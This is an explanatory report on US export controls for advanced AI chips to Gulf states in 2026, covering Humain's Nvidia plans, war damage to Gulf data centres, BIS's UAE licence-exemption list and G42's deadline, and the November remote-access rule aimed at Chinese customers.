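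In October 2026 Humain announced a further plan with Nvidia, for about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026), relaying a report in The National, describes two phases. Humain would begin installing about 6,000 B300s, needing 14 megawatts, in the last quarter of 2026. About 21,000 of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips, needing 70 megawatts, would follow in mid-2027. An unnamed US customer would take 50 of those 70 megawatts and Humain's cloud the other 20. Both Vera Rubin projects still depended on final agreements. Humain did not say whether the 84 megawatts counted toward its earlier targets.

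The 27,000 Vera Rubin chips in this plan could exceed the November 2025 license, which allows computing power equivalent to 35,000 GB300s. Nvidia advertises Vera Rubin chips as more than twice as fast as the GB300. Whether the plan exceeds the limit depends largely on whose license covers the chips for the US customer, Humain's or the customer's own.

Humain is short of data centres as well as chips. In 2025 it was building in Riyadh and Dammam and aimed to open 100 megawatts at each site in early 2026. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Humain was starting work on the first 100 megawatts of a 1.5-gigawatt campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast. A month later it was only inviting bids for another 100-megawatt site in Riyadh, a contract worth about $1 billion, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026).

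In November 2026 Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), up to $293 million is for chips, enough for about 25 megawatts, and up to $373 million is for substations and power lines that could eventually serve 1 gigawatt. Nexithon concludes that the kingdom lacks timely grid connections more than it lacks chips. That may be right, but a company waiting for licenses would also have good reason to build its power supply first.

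Saudi Arabia still needs a license for each large purchase, so it is more exposed than the UAE to changes of attitude in Washington. Jensen Huang, who had led Nvidia's sales effort in the Gulf, left the company in November 2026. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Gulf governments worried the upheaval would make US officials slower to approve exports. Soliman told Hancock that the existing deals were safe because they rested on agreements between governments. Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment also expected Nvidia to honor its contracts, but to announce fewer new ones and pay more attention to compliance.

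### The war with Iran

The war began in February 2026 with US and Israeli strikes on Iran, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. In March its missiles and drones damaged two AWS data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Iranian missiles hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain again in July, after a ceasefire collapsed. In September AWS was still reporting service disruption in the region.

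Stargate UAE has been threatened but not attacked so far. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened it and included a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and has come under attack during the war, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

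In that September report, four sources told Reuters that the UAE would probably spread the 5 gigawatts over sites around the country instead of building the single campus originally planned. Officials were considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls, and might put the most sensitive government data inside mountains. The first gigawatt would go ahead at its existing site, with some added protection. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that it kept the project's details under continuous review, which does not contradict the sources. Reuters could not establish how close the UAE was to a decision or what the changes would cost.

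Spreading out the sites would make it harder for one attack to disable them all. It would also give up some advantages of a single campus, such as shared power and cooling, and the ability to link very large numbers of chips to train one model. The loss would be smaller if the UAE mostly wants to run finished models for customers in the region, which was the stated purpose of the campus in May 2025.

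The war has raised costs even for data centers that nobody has attacked. Just Security cites a model by two of its contributors, who estimate that connecting a 100-megawatt data center took about 22 months in the UAE before the war, compared with two years in the United States. They assume a six-month construction delay, a 10% rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and war insurance costing 0.5% of the capital investment each year. Under those assumptions, a data center in the UAE probably earns a lower return than one in the United States.

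The delay alone turns a two-month lead into a four-month lag. At 0.5% of the $30 billion reported for Stargate UAE, insurance would cost $150 million a year. The article calls its assumptions relatively conservative, and the experience of AWS supports this. Its damaged data centers had been offline for more than four months when the article appeared, and none of the three assumptions covers business lost during such an outage. But the model compares financial returns, and the Gulf's main investors are states that want AI industries at home and may accept a lower return to get them. US cloud companies, which would have received four-fifths of the UAE's chips under the draft deal of May 2025, have less reason to accept a lower return.

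State-backed companies in the UAE have kept building the campus despite the fighting, taking measures to protect their workers at its height, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a report in the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah. Humain told the paper's sources that it was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors and that its plans for more than 6 gigawatts were on schedule.

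## The export rules for each Gulf state in 2026

Since 10 July 2026, separate US export rules for the UAE have let a short list of buyers there import AI chips without a license. Exports of these chips to Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman still require licenses, as they have since 2023. In November, BIS added a control in all six countries that limits how much computing power a data center may supply to Chinese companies.

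### The UAE's new Country Group

*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a final BIS rule, moved the UAE from Country Groups D:3 (chemical and biological weapons concern) and D:4 to A:5, which includes close US allies in Europe and Asia. The rule took effect on 10 July and appeared in the Federal Register on 14 July. BIS's accompanying press release, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), attributes the change to the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner of the United States and its support during the American strikes on Iran.

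Much of the rule covers goods other than chips. Emirati government agencies and approved companies can now get certain military items, satellites and equipment for oil production, desalination and civil nuclear power under License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which requires certificates and record-keeping instead of individual licenses.

Moving the UAE to A:5 would by itself have lifted BIS's license requirement for chips too, because that requirement exempted countries in A:5. To keep the requirement in place, BIS named the UAE in the paragraph on less powerful data center chips (3A090.b). For the most powerful chips (3A090.a), as the law firm Covington explains, it relied on the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement. That requirement was still in the regulations, and BIS announced plans to enforce it for the UAE. The UAE's main chip control therefore depended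 for four months on a rule that the administration had rejected.

BIS deleted the worldwide license requirement in November. The restored requirement for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 does not by itself apply to an A:5 country, so it covers the strongest chips going to the UAE only if the text names the UAE. BIS probably meant to keep the control on those chips, since it said its November additions came on top of "the current license requirements for advanced semiconductors". A supplier with an unlisted Emirati customer should still check the amended paragraph, § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A), before shipping.

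### Who can receive chips without a license

The July rule created Supplement No. 8, a list of organizations in the UAE that may receive advanced chips without a license. The table also includes the investment fund MGX, which is not on the list but received a separate promise.

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips | Other goods under STA | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and armed forces | No license | Yes | None |
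| G42 and Core42 | No license | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No license | Yes | None |
| MGX | License, with favorable review | No | Not applicable |
| Other companies | License | No | Not applicable |

BIS set no limit on the number of chips. The exemption applies only if the ultimate consignee (the party that finally receives the goods) and all end users are on the list. State-owned corporations and government contractors do not count as government agencies, so an Emirati ministry can order chips under the exemption, but the national oil company has to apply for a license.

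G42's entry is also narrower than those of the American companies. It names G42 Cloud but does not cover every subsidiary, and it omits Khazna, the data center company. The omission may not matter if Khazna only provides the building and a listed company receives and uses the chips.

BIS promised to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, but only in the rule's preamble, and Morgan Lewis points out that the promise does not authorize anything by itself. MGX may not need many licenses, though, because the exemption depends on who receives and uses the chips. MGX apparently would not have to be on the list to pay for hardware that goes to G42 or Microsoft.

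Other companies can ask to join. The commerce secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser, and BIS considers each applicant's compliance record. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which normally review export license applications, have no stated role. BIS expects the whole rule, including the parts on other goods, to reduce applications by only about 50 a year. But a single chip license can cover tens of thousands of processors, so that number is a poor guide to how much hardware will escape review.

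### G42's deadline

G42 and Core42 have about nine months of license-free access. The preamble says they must apply to keep it if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. Morgan Lewis notes that BIS did not define the phrase.

Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become an American company mostly owned by American investors, according to Just Security. That would be a large change for a company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, in which Microsoft's $1.5 billion bought only a minority stake. The regulations' definition of a "U.S. person" would be much easier to meet, because it includes any company organized under American law, whoever owns it. If BIS used that definition, G42 could qualify by reincorporating in Delaware. If BIS looked at headquarters, as it does for the American companies on the list, G42 would have to move its management but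 not necessarily change its owners.

The binding text is stricter than the preamble in one respect. Under a note to G42's entry, the authorization expires automatically on 6 April unless BIS gives notice otherwise. The note does not mention G42 becoming American, so even a restructured G42 would need BIS to give notice before the deadline.

If G42 missed the date, the expiry would mainly affect new shipments, because nothing in the entry requires it to give up chips it has already received. G42 therefore has a reason to import as many chips as it can before April, although a data center under construction can take only a limited number.

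### The November 2026 control on remote access

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent chips they were not allowed to buy, unless the data center's export license prohibited it.

The new control, § 744.24, took effect on 19 November. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the site will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country such as China, or with an ultimate parent there. Morrison Foerster's note on the rule gives the threshold as 12 million TPP. In H100s, that is

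12,000,000 ÷ 15,825 ≈ 758 chips.

The threshold is equivalent to 200 GB300s at 60,000 TPP each, or fewer than three of Nvidia's 72-processor racks. A 100-megawatt data center with 35,000 GB300s could exceed it by making less than 1% of its computing power available to such customers.

The license requirement applies to chips destined for the data center, so on the face of the rule, a supplier that knew about a large Chinese tenant would need a license for its whole shipment, not just those 200 chips. Operators therefore have a strong reason to keep Chinese customers below the limit or on separate hardware.

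BIS adds together "linked data centers", meaning sites that are networked to share work and data as one system. If the UAE spreads its planned 5 gigawatts over several sites because of the war, those sites could still count as one data center under this control.

The control also applies after delivery, so an operator that imported its chips lawfully still needs a license if it starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold. Operators already doing so on 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. BIS reviews applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose products or videos for users of shopping and social media sites, from the license requirement.

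The November control also covers the license-free sites in the UAE. BIS put it in part 744 of the regulations, and stated in July that a listing in Supplement No. 8 does not override that part's end-use and end-user license requirements. Microsoft can send chips to its Abu Dhabi data centers without a license unless it knows that a site will give Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed BIS to issue it. BIS also warned in the rule that it might downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion. The UAE now has more to lose from a downgrade than its neighbors.

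### The other five Gulf states

For the rest of the Gulf, the November rule changed the legal text more than the practice, because it restored a license requirement for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that BIS had been enforcing all along. Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman are in D:4, and none has a list like Supplement No. 8.

The same rule introduced license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers diversion risks. But it exempted companies headquartered in the United States from these requirements, as long as exporters file reports. BIS announced no such exemption for the Gulf. An American cloud company may therefore find it easier to send chips to Malaysia than to Saudi Arabia.

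**Saudi Arabia** has a strategic AI partnership with the United States, and Humain received an export license in November 2025. Suppliers need a license to export chips to the kingdom even when the customer is American. Amazon can equip a data center in the UAE without a license, but it needs one for the "AI Zone" it plans with Humain in Riyadh. The same rules apply to xAI, whose main project with Humain is in the kingdom. Just Security expects Saudi Arabia to seek the same treatment as the UAE, and doubts that Washington can keep treating the two differently. Morgan Lewis thinks the UAE rule will serve as the template if other Gulf states get similar treatment. Saudi Arabia can already support its case by citing its status as a major non-NATO ally, which Trump granted in November 2025.

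**Qatar** wants to host AI computing, but less is known about how many American chips it has sought. Ooredoo, its state-controlled telecoms company, agreed in June 2024 to install Nvidia technology in data centers in several countries, including Qatar, Kuwait and Oman, but did not say which chips it would get. In December 2025 Qai, an AI company set up by Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, announced a $20 billion venture with the Canadian investor Brookfield to build AI infrastructure in Qatar and abroad. A month later Qatar and the UAE signed Pax Silica, a US-led declaration on securing supply chains for AI and semiconductors, in the same week.

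None of these agreements replaces an export license. When the Commerce Department announced its approvals in November 2025, it named G42 and Humain but no Qatari company. That is weak evidence that Qatar had been refused or had not asked, because BIS normally keeps individual licenses confidential, and Qatari companies, or American ones building there, may hold unannounced licenses. It is also unclear whether Qatar has asked for a list of its own. Qatar can profit from AI computing without importing all the chips, because its wealth fund can invest in data centers abroad, as the Brookfield venture allows.

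**Kuwait** invests heavily in data centers abroad, while its AI ventures at home have struggled, according to Just Security. Microsoft said in March 2025 that it intended to build a cloud region in Kuwait for AI services. Microsoft's listing in Supplement No. 8 would not help it in Kuwait, because the list covers only the UAE.

**Bahrain** still needs licenses for advanced chips, even though it has a free trade agreement with the United States and hosts the headquarters of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet. Amazon has had a cloud region there since 2019, but its main problem in the short term is damage from Iranian strikes rather than the license requirement.

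**Oman** also has a free trade agreement with the United States, but chip exports there still need licenses. It has no announced chip agreement on the scale of the Saudi or Emirati ones. The Ooredoo plan is the clearest sign of Omani demand for Nvidia hardware.

### How far did BIS free the UAE's chips?

Lawyers and security analysts disagree about how much the July rule eases exports to the UAE. Just Security wrote that it gives the Emirati government and G42 "near-unfettered access" to American AI technology, and that companies like G42 can now buy millions of chips. Morgan Lewis wrote that the rule "does not generally ease exports of advanced computing items to the UAE". Squire Patton Boggs argued in *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* that press reports of license-free access are overstated, because the rule widens the use of license exceptions but does not remove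 licensing requirements.

The rule's text supports Morgan Lewis's reading for the UAE as a whole. Most Emirati companies still need licenses to buy the chips, although Just Security implies that the country's move to Country Group A:5 ended that requirement. State-backed companies as a group cannot buy freely either, because BIS expressly excluded state-owned corporations.

For the listed bodies, Just Security's account is more accurate. Under the regulation, "a license is not required" when they are the recipients and users, so Squire Patton Boggs' description does not fit the chip provisions. These bodies also account for much of the expected demand, since the draft deal of May 2025 divided the chips between G42 and American companies, and BIS has listed eight of the largest American buyers. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) also forecasts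 potentially significant additional exports. The main limits on G42 are its April deadline and the controls on how it uses the chips.

### The dispute over oversight and business ties

Just Security mainly objects that Washington gave up its means of supervising these data centers. Licenses carried security and reporting conditions, but listed bodies can now import chips without a license. The conditions on existing licenses have probably lapsed too, because under a standing provision of the export regulations, they stop binding a buyer once the same goods can be exported without a license. G42 may keep its safeguards voluntarily or under its agreement with Microsoft, but BIS would have less power to enforce them.

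The article also warned that Chinese companies could now rent computing power in the UAE more easily, because the limits on remote access had been license conditions. BIS addressed much of this concern in November by again requiring a license for large-scale access by Chinese companies. For the four months in between, listed operators faced only the narrower restrictions on weapons and military-intelligence work. Access below 12 million TPP remains possible, and enforcement depends on operators identifying who really owns their customers. A Chinese company could still evade the control through a front company elsewhere if nobody in the supply chain had reason to know.

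The November rule did less to address the other security concerns. It did not again require the listed bodies to report regularly as a condition of their access. Just Security had also warned that model weights would be harder to protect from theft once the US government knew less about what happened in Gulf data centers, and in November BIS repealed the export controls on weights.

Just Security found that the United States got no new Emirati security commitments in return and no visible concessions on China or Russia, apart from the reported promise about G42's ownership. The Commerce Department argues that the UAE had already earned better treatment. BIS cites the military partnership, the UAE's own system of trade controls and the US export control officer stationed in the country. BIS also says that the UAE "reaffirmed" its commitment to match its domestic AI investments with investments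 in the United States. That commitment may be valuable, but it dates from May 2025, so it does not rebut the charge that Washington got little new.

The most politically damaging criticism concerns World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company founded by the Trump family and the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy. According to Just Security, Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs both G42 and MGX, bought a half-billion-dollar stake in the company before G42 got its license in November 2025. MGX had separately chosen World Liberty's dollar-backed digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance. In May 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren raised that deal with the federal ethics office as a conflict of interest.

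World Liberty has denied any connection between Tahnoon's investment and chip policy, and the White House says Trump's children manage his assets in a trust. The timing does not prove that the investment influenced policy. The administration had other reasons to favor the UAE, including the war and the investment pledges, and it kept G42 waiting for months after the May 2025 announcements. But BIS promised MGX favorable review in a single sentence of the July rule, without explaining why that fund deserved it.
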